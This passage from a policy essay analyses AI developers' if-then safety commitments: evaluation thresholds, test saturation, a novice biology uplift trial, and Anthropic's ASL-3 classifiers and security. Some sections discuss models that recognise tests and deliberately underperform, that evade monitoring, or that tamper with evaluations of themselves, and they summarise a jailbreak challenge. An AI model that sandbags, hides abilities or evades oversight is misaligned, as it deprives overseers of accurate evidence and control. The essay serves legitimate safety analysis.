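So waiting is better, and nearly all of the gain comes from having better safeguards. Expected spending falls only from 10 to about 6. If the later safeguards also failed 8 percent of the time, waiting would cost 68. Waiting beats acting now only if their failure rate is below about 4 percent. In this example, a developer that expects to learn nothing useful about the remedy has no reason to wait.

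The result also holds when there is no doubt that the danger is real. If p is 1, so that the capability is certain to arrive, acting now costs 90 and waiting costs 70. Enormous stakes don't automatically favour acting now either. As L grows, the costs of the safeguards become negligible, and the comparison depends on which policy is more likely to fail once the capability exists. The probability of failure is 8 percent for acting now and about 5.9 percent for waiting.

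The weak point is k, the chance of a broken promise. If k is 30 percent instead of 3, the expected loss from waiting rises to about 165, more than three times that of acting now. The two policies tie when k is about 6 percent or, with k at 3 percent, when the chance of a missed or late trigger is about 5 percent. Nobody can estimate a company's reliability to within a few percentage points, especially years ahead and under commercial pressure. People who disagree about whether to trust the company can therefore reach opposite conclusions even if they agree on every other number.

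A developer can also do some of the work early. Suppose it spends 4 now on groundwork, such as general security and ways of shutting a model down, and another 8 on the remaining safeguards if the trigger fires. Suppose the groundwork alone would prevent 40 percent of disasters if the rest of the plan failed. The expected loss is then 4 + 0.5 × [0.951 × 18 + 0.049 × 600], or about 27, which is lower than for either acting now or waiting. If the groundwork gave no protection without the later safeguards, the expected loss would be 37, slightly worse than simply waiting.

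A still more cautious developer could implement the early safeguards in full and replace them if the trigger condition is met. If the trigger fails or the developer breaks its promise, the early safeguards remain in place.

| Policy | Expected loss if k = 3% | Expected loss if k = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 50 | 50 |
| Wait for the trigger | 35 | 165 |
| Groundwork now, the rest later | 27 | 104 |
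| Act now, replace later | 22 | 30 |

Paying twice is best here because early safeguards are cheap compared with the disaster. If they cost 30 instead of 10, paying twice would cost 42 at the lower k, which is worse than waiting, and the groundwork policy would be best at 27. This fits Karnofsky's rule that developers should adopt cheap safeguards straight away and keep if-then commitments for the expensive ones. But the less a company can rely on its own future conduct, the more protection it should put in place early. With k at 30 percent, paying twice would cost 50 even if early safeguards cost 30, compared with 104 and 165 for the two policies that put off the main safeguards.

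### How much warning is enough

The calculation hides time inside m, since a trigger that fires too late counts as a miss. Written out, the condition for waiting to work is:

warning time > lead time + decision time

Warning time runs from the moment the trigger fires to the moment the danger could do irreversible harm. Lead time is the time needed to build the safeguard. Decision time, which people tend to leave out, is the time spent on steps such as checking for a false alarm, arguing about the result and getting approval. OceanGate had eleven months' warning from its gauges and could have stopped the dives in a day, but it never decided to.

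A safety buffer gives developers warning time, but the faster models improve, the less time a fixed buffer gives. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, a model would use up the sixfold buffer in Anthropic's 2023 policy in about nine months. With tests every three months, a model that fell just short of the warning line at one test might not be caught until the next, leaving about six months. At fourfold growth a year, the same policy would leave about a year.

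Six months may be enough time to build a new filter, but it is far too short for the hardest security work. In 2026 Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable probability of models reaching the company's next thresholds within two years, and that people generally understood those thresholds to require protection against theft by state-backed attackers. He saw no plausible way to build that protection in two years without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the company's work so heavily that the effect would be similar. The condition for waiting therefore failed before the trigger had fired, because the protection would take longer to build than the warning allowed, even though the threshold was foreseen.

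A fallback pause is meant to keep the commitment workable in such a case. If the developer stops development, its own models get no more dangerous while it finishes the safeguard, so the warning only has to come early enough for the developer to decide and stop. That condition is much easier to meet, but it depends entirely on the developer actually stopping, and a pause does nothing about rivals who continue. Without a credible pause, the developer has to finish every safeguard before the danger arrives.

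### Dangers that may appear only in very capable systems

Karnofsky's example of an AI weapons adviser meets the timing condition fairly comfortably. Evaluators can look for the capability while the model is still on the company's servers. A malicious novice who got hold of the model would then need months in a laboratory, which would give further warning if anyone were watching.

Waiting for evidence is much less suitable when the risk is an AI that pursues goals its developers never intended. The danger comes from the model itself, so there is no delay of months while a novice turns its advice into a weapon. Capability tests don't show what a model will try to do, and a capable enough model could behave well because it has worked out that it is being tested. Some dangerous behaviour may also be impossible in weaker systems. For example, a model may need a certain level of skill before it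 can evade monitoring. Karnofsky, who is more hopeful than the critics, accepted in 2026 that some key risks may not emerge until systems are highly advanced, which would make them hard to study and fix beforehand.

In the illustrative calculation, this amounts to a much larger m. If evaluators miss the danger half the time, the expected loss from waiting rises from 35 to about 263. But early safeguards against a poorly understood danger would probably be worse too. If they failed 60 percent of the time, the expected loss from acting now would be 310. Waiting would then be the better policy, but both would be terrible. With losses this high, it would be sensible to question the 0.5 chance that the capability arrives at all, which a developer can lower by not building the model. Critics take this position, but the calculation omits it because it compares only early and late safeguards.

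People who expect gradual progress reply that m is far below 50 percent. If abilities improve in small steps, a model that can deceive its overseers a little will come before one that can deceive them completely. The first attempts at deception should be clumsy enough for researchers to catch and study. Christiano's confidence in early signs rests on a similar expectation, as does Hubinger's argument that dangerous capabilities will tend to rise together.

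Events in 2025 and 2026 support part of this. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from chemical and biological misuse was low. More than nine months later, after a large effort that included a randomised controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, so the warning had come well before any clear danger. By then models had also shown what looked like deception, or something close to it, without being able to do catastrophic harm.

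But Yudkowsky and Soares also expected early signs, and expected people to explain them away, so early signs alone can't settle the argument. The two sides disagree about whether anyone will learn enough from the signs, and act on them, before a model succeeds.

Anthropic also ran into a problem that the defenders had not expected: it could not show that the risk was low or that it was high. Karnofsky came to think he had been wrong to imagine a single line that a model would cross early enough to prevent serious risk, yet late enough for the evidence to persuade governments. A company can install a filter because it suspects a risk, but getting rivals and legislators to accept a halt takes far more evidence. Collecting that evidence uses up the warning time, so a signal that comes early enough for a filter can come too late for a halt.

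The risk from misaligned AI may stay in the grey zone longer than the risk from weapons advice. An evaluator can describe an experiment that would show a model helping novices make a pathogen, even if nobody is allowed to run it. But the only fully convincing demonstration that an AI could seize control is an actual takeover. Other evidence has to come from weaker models, or from test environments that a capable model may recognise as tests. Gradual progress makes this evidence more useful because each model resembles the last, but evaluators still can't tell from it which step will make a model dangerous.

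### Warnings that have come and gone

Under the idea of retroactive if-then commitments, companies should act as if they had promised in 2020 to pause at signs of deception. They would pause now, at least until safety researchers agreed on which safeguards the behaviour calls for and companies had put them fully in place. On this view, a model that only came close to meeting the condition is also reason to stop, because companies should stop when a system looks as if it might be dangerous.

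Anyone who makes up a commitment today that could have been written in 2020 knows what models went on to do, and can pick conditions that models have since met. They could as easily pick a condition that still hasn't been met and use it to argue that all is well. A fair test would need commitments that people wrote down at the time, including those whose conditions no model has come near meeting.

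The proposed halt would also be hard to end, because "until researchers agree" sets no deadline and AI safety researchers disagree about a great deal. Supporters of an indefinite halt may not mind, but a company that wanted to comply would have no way of knowing what to build. Critics found the same fault in the policies' own unwritten levels.

Still, there are two possible explanations for what happened to those warnings. People may have learned that the warnings meant less than they had seemed to, or the warnings may have been as serious as they seemed and the people who should have acted found reasons not to.

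The first explanation has some merit. In 2020, it was natural to picture a deceptive AI as a highly capable one with a settled plan. The models that later behaved deceptively were much weaker, and some may have been imitating stories about AI or reacting to a test designed to tempt them. To illustrate how much this could matter with invented numbers, suppose there is a 10 percent chance that dangerously misaligned AI is on the way, and a 90 percent chance that deceptive behaviour would appear first if it is. An observer who thought harmless AI would show such behaviour only 5 percent of the time should raise the estimate from 10 to 67 percent on seeing it. If harmless AI turns out to show it 60 percent of the time, the estimate should rise only to about 14 percent.

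That is a good reason to drop the old trigger, but not to ignore the behaviour, because 14 percent is still above the 10 percent risk that the critics already considered intolerable. The lack of a catastrophe is also little reassurance, because a model too weak to cause one would have been harmless whatever it was trying to do.

What people do after discounting a warning helps to tell the explanations apart. If they have learned something, they should be able to write down what they would now accept as a sign of danger before they see it. Under the Thames plan, new projections may change the year by which London needs higher walls, but the required heights stay the same. An AI company that explains away one sign of danger without naming another has changed its standard, as if the Thames planners had changed the required heights.

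The ASL-3 decision suggests that the failure has more to do with people and the arrangements they work under than with the warnings. The evidence about biological misuse in May 2025 was also ambiguous, and Anthropic could have spent the next nine months debating it. It acted because its policy already set out what to do if it could not rule the danger out, and particular people at the company were responsible for doing it. No company had promised to pause in response to deceptive behaviour, so when the behaviour appeared, each observer could decide that it didn't count as a warning. The ASL-3 decision is only one case, however, and it required filters and security measures that let Anthropic keep releasing models. A warning that required a company to stop would put far more strain on the people who had to act on it.

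## Measuring whether a trigger has been reached

When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, it did not know whether its model had reached the trigger, and nine months of further work did not settle the question. Nobody can directly observe whether a model would help someone cause a catastrophe, so evaluators have to infer it from something easier to observe.

### From a feared outcome to a decision

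The inference starts from a feared outcome, such as a terrorist releasing a dangerous virus. A threat model describes who would attempt it, with what resources, what stops them today, and how an AI model could help them overcome that obstacle. The capability threshold, or trigger, sets how much help from a model would be too much. A proxy test is a task that evaluators can safely run and that should provide evidence about whether a model has reached the threshold. Someone at the company then has to review the results and decide whether it has.

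A mistake at any of these steps carries through to the end. Karnofsky wrote in 2024 that people who build threat models for AI often start from past catastrophes and ask how the risk would change if more people could cause similar ones. Nobody had yet published an in-depth report of this kind for the triggers he proposed. Companies still lacked information in 2026. In the system card (a long report on a model's testing) for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that it had a limited understanding of who the attackers would be and which capabilities mattered, partly because it could not access some of the relevant information. The experts it surveyed generally thought that tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill people acquire through practice, was important, but some thought its importance as a barrier was overstated. A model that has mastered the textbooks changes little if tacit knowledge is what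 stops most attackers, but could be very dangerous if it isn't.

The wording of the threshold is another source of error. Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold is the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, to make and use weapons of mass destruction. Evaluators could reasonably apply that phrase to a model that doubles an attacker's chance of success from 1 to 2 percent, or to one that raises it from 1 to 20 percent, which would be far worse.

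A proxy test may overstate a model's ability because the model memorised similar questions during training, or understate it because the evaluators didn't draw out the model's best work. The Carnegie Endowment primer suggests a way to keep quick tests close to the threat model. A human expert plays the part of a future AI, advising novices over a chat service while they attempt harmless laboratory work. The evaluators see where the novices get stuck and write questions for real models about those sticking points.

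Even a clear score doesn't settle the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the "responsible scaling officer" judge all the evidence together, and they may face commercial pressure to read it favourably. The thresholds can also change. In one trial, Anthropic asked biologists with PhD-level expertise to write out the steps for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders counted critical failures out of a possible 18. The company had earlier said that an average below 4.5 among people using the model would be an important signal. After consulting experts, it lowered the figure to 1.8, saying this better reflected the problems people would meet in a real laboratory. Participants using a later model will therefore have to make far fewer critical failures than before to reach the threshold. Those using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6, so the change didn't affect the verdict on that model.

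### Ruling out and ruling in

Evaluators use some tests to show that a model lacks a capability and others to show that it has one. Anthropic calls these rule-out and rule-in evaluations, and most of its tests are the first kind.

A rule-out test is a task that any dangerous model should be able to do, so a model that fails it is probably safe. Passing is only weak evidence that a model is dangerous, just as most people who can swim one length of a pool couldn't swim the English Channel.

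A rule-in test has to resemble the real task much more closely. Karnofsky proposed "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run and use within a year or so. For the weapons adviser, the model might have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passed might still be less dangerous in the real world than in the laboratory, but nobody would have a practical way to find out. Karnofsky argued that the developer should then assume there is a strong possibility that the model has the capability, and act accordingly. Even people who never run a limit eval can use it to design cheaper rule-out tests, because any task that a model would need to master first can serve as one.

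On a set of long virology tasks, Anthropic treated a score below 50 percent as ruling out its ASL-3 threshold and a score above 80 percent as evidence for ruling it in, with more testing needed in between. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79 percent on one task and 90 percent on the other. It was a stronger biology model overall than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, yet Sonnet 4.5 had scored 89 percent on the first task, so landing one point above or below a cutoff means little.

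By then Anthropic was already applying ASL-3 safeguards, so the more important question was whether Opus 4.6 had reached the next threshold, the ability to substantially help a state weapons programme. Anthropic's automated tests for that ability were largely saturated, meaning models now scored so well that the results could no longer rule it out.

### An illustrative test that stops working

To see how saturation affects the evidence, suppose that before any testing, evaluators put the chance that a new model is dangerous at 20 percent. Their test flags 90 percent of dangerous models and clears 80 percent of safe ones. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 are dangerous and 800 are safe. The test correctly flags 180 dangerous models and wrongly flags 160 safe ones, so a flagged model has a 53 percent chance (180/340) of being dangerous. The test clears 640 safe models and 20 dangerous ones, so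 a cleared model has a 3 percent chance (20/660) of being dangerous.

A few years later, safe models have improved at biology in general, and most of them do well on the test too. The test now clears only 20 percent of safe models, though it still flags 90 percent of dangerous ones.

| | Test clears 80% of safe models | Test clears 20% of safe models |
|---|---|---|
| Models that the test flags | 34% | 82% |
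| Chance that a flagged model is dangerous | 53% | 22% |
| Chance that a cleared model is dangerous | 3% | 11% |

A positive result now raises the estimate only from 20 to 22 percent. Negative results are rarer and less reassuring. The test still catches dangerous models as well as before, so evaluators who checked only whether it missed dangerous models would find nothing wrong.

This puts a developer in the grey zone, where it can show neither that a risk is low nor that it is high. Suppose the company calls a risk low if it is under 5 percent and high if it is over 50 percent. The original test always put the risk in one category or the other, because 3 percent is low and 53 percent is high. With the saturated test, 22 and 11 percent both fall between those thresholds, so the company is in the grey zone whatever the result.

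The final estimate also depends almost entirely on what people believed beforehand, so people who disagreed about the danger before the test will still disagree after it. If the evaluators had started at 40 percent because newer models are generally more capable, a positive result would have raised their estimate only to 43 percent.

A harder test could get the company out of the grey zone. If it also caught 90 percent of dangerous models and cleared 80 percent of safe ones, and its errors were independent of the easy test's, a model's 22 percent chance of being dangerous would rise to 56 percent after a positive result or fall to 3 percent after a negative one. In biology, such a test may require months of laboratory work with human volunteers.

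### The novice trial

In February 2026 Anthropic described its own "zone of ambiguity" in biology, which it attributed to saturation, since its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly and easily. It had looked for better evidence, partly by supporting a large trial in a physical laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous.

Anthropic did not name the trial, but it was probably the one Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had described six days earlier in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They thank four Anthropic employees for help with the study, and one of their funders was the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that brings together the major AI developers. Neither Anthropic nor the researchers confirm the match.

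The research group Active Site ran the trial from June to August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. It randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Participants used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which supplies they needed. The assessors didn't know which group each sample came from.

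The main measure was how many participants completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 participants with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759).

Too few people finished for the trial to show that the models didn't help. When planning its size, Hong and colleagues had assumed success rates of 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

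Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8 percent completed the cell-growing task, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). The AI group also had a higher success rate at reaching 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked. After seeing the low completion rates, the researchers designed an analysis that pooled all the tasks. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

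These results don't show whether the models had reached a trigger like Karnofsky's, which he tentatively put at more than a 10 percent chance of success. Four successes out of 77 are compatible with a true rate of about 2 to 13 percent. In some ways the tasks were easier than making a weapon, because nobody had to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into a single project. But the participants had 156 hours and were learning to use the models as they went, whereas Karnofsky's imagined attacker has six months and a strong motive. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

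Subject experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, had expected success rates in the trial of 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it. After they learned the results and saw one another's forecasts, their estimates of biological risk moved much closer together, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

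Another proxy test produced a very different result in the same month. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices computer-based biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. They also outscored experts, who worked without AI, on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. The low end of this confidence interval is about equal to the high end of the interval for the pooled laboratory estimate. However, this study measured how accurately novices answered questions, while the laboratory work measured practical tasks such as keeping cells alive. Which is the better guide to the danger depends on how much the need for hands-on skill holds attackers back, and Anthropic's experts disagreed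 about that.

Laboratory trials are also slow. In an essay on the trial's lessons, one of its senior researchers reported that four new frontier models came out while it was running (METR, 2026). The work took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million. By the time the results appeared, companies had released more capable models than most the participants had used. The researcher proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that companies run on each new model. This would work only if a company could tighten its safeguards after release, which it can't do once it has published a model's weights.

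### Opus 4.6 and the AI research threshold

Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of its own staff to judge whether the threshold on automating AI research had been reached, whereas biologists could at least describe the experiment they would like to run.

Anthropic's AI R&D-4 threshold is the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic worries that models able to do large amounts of AI research could speed up progress so much that its methods of managing risk fall behind. By February 2026, Opus 4.6 had passed most of the automated tests meant to show that a model lacks this ability. In one test, it achieved a 427-fold speedup on a piece of low-level code. Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours to reach 300-fold. But a model can do very well on well-defined problems like this one and still be unable to manage a week of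 loosely specified research.

Anthropic asked 16 members of its technical staff whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. Eleven thought it unlikely, three thought it likely, and two said it could already do so. The company then contacted the five who had given the more worrying answers. It reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. It concluded that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

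Outside reviewers found this unconvincing. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) pointed out that the most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so sixteen people who each put the chance at 40 percent would have given the same unanimous result. One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. The survey's wording may also have nudged people, as it asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR had no reason to believe Anthropic pressed the five hard, but noted that following up only on worrying answers can skew the total. It also objected to the threshold itself, because research could speed up enormously without the model completely replacing a researcher, for example if AI systems ran all the experiments and humans only chose the direction.

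METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, though it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's published evidence alone. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. These are good reasons, but much of the evidence came after release, and a trigger is supposed to work before then.

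Anthropic described the case as a "gray zone" and expected that models in the near future could well cross the threshold. As a precaution, it published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work, much as its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic was right to release the model with ASL-3 safeguards but that its system for making such decisions had broken down. He added that every other company's system was worse.

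### The judgements of late 2026

Anthropic has since rewritten the thresholds. In May 2026 it revised the one for novel chemical and biological weapons to more closely match the threat it was worried about. Mowshowitz observed in *Anthropic Risk Report* that by August the definitions were much more specific and detailed. More detail leaves less room for argument about what counts as crossing a threshold. But when a company rewrites a threshold as its models approach it, outsiders also find it harder to tell whether the models or the standard have changed.

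Anthropic's biology thresholds now separate known weapons from novel ones. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower threshold, for known weapons. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had not reached the higher threshold, for novel weapons. It considered the risk from automated AI research low, and METR's findings were consistent with that.

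Anthropic released the next version on 9 November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, with extra safeguards in Fable for general use. Anthropic again judged that the model had not crossed the higher biology threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed, but doubted that tests like Anthropic's would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. He criticized one of the company's threat models for autonomous AI much more harshly, under the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here".

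### Getting a model's best performance

A test result also depends on how hard the evaluators tried. On the code-speed task, Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speedup only with an experimental scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. With Anthropic's standard scaffold, it achieved 190-fold. On the company's scale, the first result corresponds to more than 40 hours of expert work and the second to a little under 8. An evaluator who tried only the standard scaffold would have badly underestimated the model.

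Elicitation is the effort to avoid this mistake. It includes prompting the model well, giving it suitable tools, and removing its trained refusals. Users are often poor at it. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often did better than the novices using them. A trial with human participants therefore measures what those people could get out of a model at the time, and a more practised user might get much more.

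In October 2024, a year into its first policy, Anthropic reported several lapses in its own testing. Some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, including chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, and best-of-N sampling, in which it makes several attempts and evaluators count the best. If a model solves a problem on 20 percent of attempts, it has an 89 percent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of solving it at least once in ten independent tries. The higher figure matters because an attacker who can recognise a working answer needs only one success. Anthropic thought it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated its models, and began tracking such gaps.

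Anthropic also finished one round of evaluations three days late. It said the delay had allowed better elicitation, and it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six so that its teams would not have to rush. Careful testing takes time, but a model can improve in the meantime, so a longer interval needs a larger safety buffer.

Anthropic had not established the sixfold buffer that its 2023 policy called for. The company admitted that, in one domain, it had not designed its evaluations to show that margin, and its techniques could not predict buffers with confidence. Instead, it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered the danger minimal at the time because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly.

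To set such a buffer, evaluators need to know how quickly a test score rises with effective compute. Suppose they estimate that it rises 10 points with each doubling. Sixfold growth is about 2.6 doublings, so they would place the warning line 26 points below the dangerous level. If the score actually rises 20 points per doubling in that range, the model will gain those 26 points with only about 2.5-fold growth. Anthropic's policy allowed fourfold growth between tests, so a model could go from just below the warning line to past the dangerous level without being tested in between.

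### Models that recognise tests

When evaluators try to elicit a model's abilities, they assume that it will do its best if they set it up properly. That assumption is weaker for models that can recognise a test. Researchers have found that leading models can often tell a test from ordinary use, and that a developer can prompt or train a model to do badly on selected dangerous subjects while doing normally on others. These findings show that a model could hide an ability, but they don't show that released models routinely do so.

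In the illustrative example, suppose that a third of the dangerous models the original test would have caught now underperform on purpose. The test then catches 60 percent of dangerous models instead of 90, and the chance that a cleared model is dangerous rises from 3 to 11 percent, as high as for the saturated test. Repeating the test wouldn't help, because a model that hides an ability once will probably hide it again. Evaluators would need other evidence, which they could get, for example, by training the model further to bring out the hidden ability or by examining its internal workings.

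The problem matters most when the model itself is the danger, because a model trying to escape control would have a strong reason to appear incapable. Models are also becoming part of the testing process. Under time pressure, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that evaluated it and to analyse the results. The company found no sign of dangerous aims and did not think this a significant risk for that model, but acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such access to influence the measurement of its own capabilities.

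### Acting on what nobody can rule out

Anthropic handles the grey zone by treating a model as having crossed a threshold whenever the company can't confidently show that it hasn't. This protects well against missed triggers. In the illustrative example, the saturated test flags 820 of the 1,000 models. A developer that treats all 820 as dangerous will protect against 180 of the 200 dangerous models, but it will also put safeguards on 640 safe ones, which is between three and four false alarms for every real one.

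How many false alarms are acceptable depends on the response they trigger. A developer can tolerate many if the response is a filter that occasionally refuses a biologist's legitimate question, but 640 needless halts to development would be very hard to defend. As with the ASL-3 decision, the precaution for Opus 4.6 was manageable, since Anthropic only had to write a report and could still release the model.

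The remedy also relies on the company to admit that it can't rule out a capability. A developer that accepts weak evidence, such as a survey whose lowest answer is "under 50 percent", can say the threshold hasn't been crossed and avoid the precaution. Outside review helps, but METR's reviewers finished their work on Opus 4.6 more than two months after its release.

Persuading others to act is even harder. Anthropic found that its own uncertainty made "a weak external case" for action across the industry, and the example shows why. Someone who began with a 20 percent estimate of danger is now at 22 percent, and may think that is enough to justify a filter. The same positive result moves a sceptic from 2 percent to only 2.2 percent, whereas the original test would have moved them to about 8 percent.

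This also strains the agreement between worried and sceptical people that if-then commitments were meant to make possible. The sceptics agreed to safeguards for models that have a dangerous capability. The precautionary rule requires safeguards whenever nobody can show that the capability is absent, which can happen once tests are saturated, even if the danger never arrives.

A developer can still decide what to prepare. METR's essay on the trial recommends that companies build and test safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because recent filters for weapons-related requests probably took teams of engineers months to develop. Using the filters early would also let companies reduce the number of harmless scientific questions blocked.

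## Naming the safeguards in advance

A company can build a safeguard early only if it knows which one it will need. Some if-then commitments name the safeguard, some specify only what it has to achieve, and some commit the company only to working it out later. These three kinds can look much the same in a policy summary, but they reflect very different amounts of planning.

### Three kinds of "then"

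A developer can promise a specific measure, such as requiring two people to approve any access to the model weights. Its staff can then estimate the cost, start work before any model reaches the trigger, and show an auditor when they have finished. But the developer chooses the measure before anyone has seen the attack, so it could install everything on its list and still lose its weights to a thief who found another way in.

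A developer can instead promise a result, as in Karnofsky's weapons-adviser example, where a determined user must reliably fail to get weapons advice out of a model. The promise still applies when attackers change their methods, and engineers know what they have to achieve. But a company can promise a result without knowing how to produce it, and someone has to judge whether it has succeeded. Anthropic's 2023 policy said that non-state attackers should be unlikely to steal the weights of an ASL-3 model, and that a state should be able to do so only at "significant expense". One critic wanted Anthropic to replace that phrase with a sum of money and have an independent group attack the defences to check the figure.

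A company that promises to define a safeguard later commits only to writing the definition before it trains or releases the model. The same critic pointed out that Anthropic could keep its promise about ASL-4 by publishing a blog post saying it would use an updated version of its existing training method and further improve its security. A defender replied that Anthropic had deliberately left the safeguards undefined because nobody could see far enough ahead to specify them. That may be true, but it only explains why there was no plan for ASL-4.

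### How Anthropic built ASL-3

ASL-3 is the best example so far of a company promising a result and then finding measures to achieve it. When Anthropic made the promise in 2023, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak, one that works reliably across a whole subject. The policy's deployment standard later required safeguards that made the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous capability.

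In October 2024, 13 months after making the promise, Anthropic published a non-binding description of the safeguards it planned: controlling who had access, filtering prompts and answers in real time, analysing conversations more thoroughly afterwards, and repairing the filters quickly when someone found a jailbreak. All of these were in place when Anthropic activated ASL-3 seven months later, on 22 May 2025.

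According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company saw some improvement in Claude 3.7 Sonnet on tests related to biological weapons and decided to apply ASL-3 protections to its next most advanced model, whether or not it had shown that the model needed them. It wanted to be ready early and expected to need practice. The question was still open when it released that model, Claude Opus 4, so it reserved the right to return to ASL-2 if further testing showed that the old safeguards were enough.

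Experts had told Anthropic that a novice trying to make a weapon would benefit mostly from help with long processes, which would mean asking a model dozens of questions over weeks or months. Anthropic therefore designed the filters to stop universal jailbreaks, which would give an attacker that kind of sustained help. The filters often block single facts too, such as the chemical formula for sarin, but Anthropic didn't design them to make those facts unobtainable.

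The filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, are separate language models that monitor Claude's inputs and outputs and can block an answer as Claude writes it. To train them, Anthropic sorted uses of its models into those that were prohibited, those that were clearly permissible, and those that might be legitimate but bear on weapons, then had a model generate examples of each. The threshold covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but at first the classifiers covered only biological weapons.

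Other measures are meant to catch what the classifiers miss. Slower, more accurate classifiers check for jailbreaks afterward. Outside firms watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks, and Anthropic pays people up to $26,000 for reporting one. Anthropic can often adjust the classifiers within ten days, though a deeper flaw might take months to fix. Customers with a legitimate need, such as some researchers, can apply for an exemption.

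The security measures protect the weights. Anthropic required two people to authorise sensitive actions, controlled which software could run on staff computers, and limited how fast data could leave its systems. Crouse (2025), in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, described this last limit as a way to stop anyone from stealing the complete weights. The limit works because the weights are large. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that they take up one terabyte. A thief with a connection of 10 gigabits per second could copy them in about 13 minutes. At 10 megabits per second, copying them would take more than nine days, which would give the security team a much better chance of noticing.

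### Did it meet the standard?

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argues that the company had done what it promised. The most detailed evidence comes from a public challenge in which participants tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model protected by an earlier set of classifiers. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got through all eight. Those four took an estimated 50 hours on average, and none took less than 33.

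Their answers also tended to be less useful. Averaged over the eight questions, they scored 4.8 for detail, compared with 7.0 for a version of the model that didn't refuse. The gap was partly because participants moved on once they had a passing score. On one question, the jailbroken answers scored higher.

This is good evidence that universal jailbreaks had become much harder to find, but weaker evidence about the system Anthropic released. The challenge concerned chemical weapons, whereas the first deployed classifiers covered biological ones. Anthropic also acknowledged that the deployed classifiers might be less robust because they were smaller and meant to block fewer legitimate requests. Tests of later versions found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, all of which the company said it could fix. Even four successes out of 339 would be too many if one of the four had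 published the method, because others could then have used it without spending 50 hours finding their own. Anthropic therefore relies heavily on finding jailbreaks and repairing the classifiers quickly.

Anthropic had to decide what "robust" meant before it could claim to have met the standard. It saw no way to set a numerical threshold, because nobody has solid statistics on how often AI would help someone make such a weapon. Instead, it read the standard as requiring it to identify the most likely paths to harm and put "significant obstacles" in the way. It rejected stricter readings that would have required it to block every path or make its safeguards 100 percent effective. It admitted that its protection was weaker against an attacker who needed only a little help from the model.

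The interpretation is reasonable, and no filter could meet the strictest reading. But Anthropic wrote the promise, decided what the promise meant once the safeguards were nearly ready, and then judged that it had kept its word. A reader of the 2023 policy could not have predicted that "significant obstacles" would be enough. Publishing the reasoning at least let outsiders disagree with it. Doing so also affected later decisions inside the company. Karnofsky wrote that when colleagues proposed changing the classifiers or granting an exemption, people often objected that they would have to explain it in the next version of the report.

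### What the promise made Anthropic do

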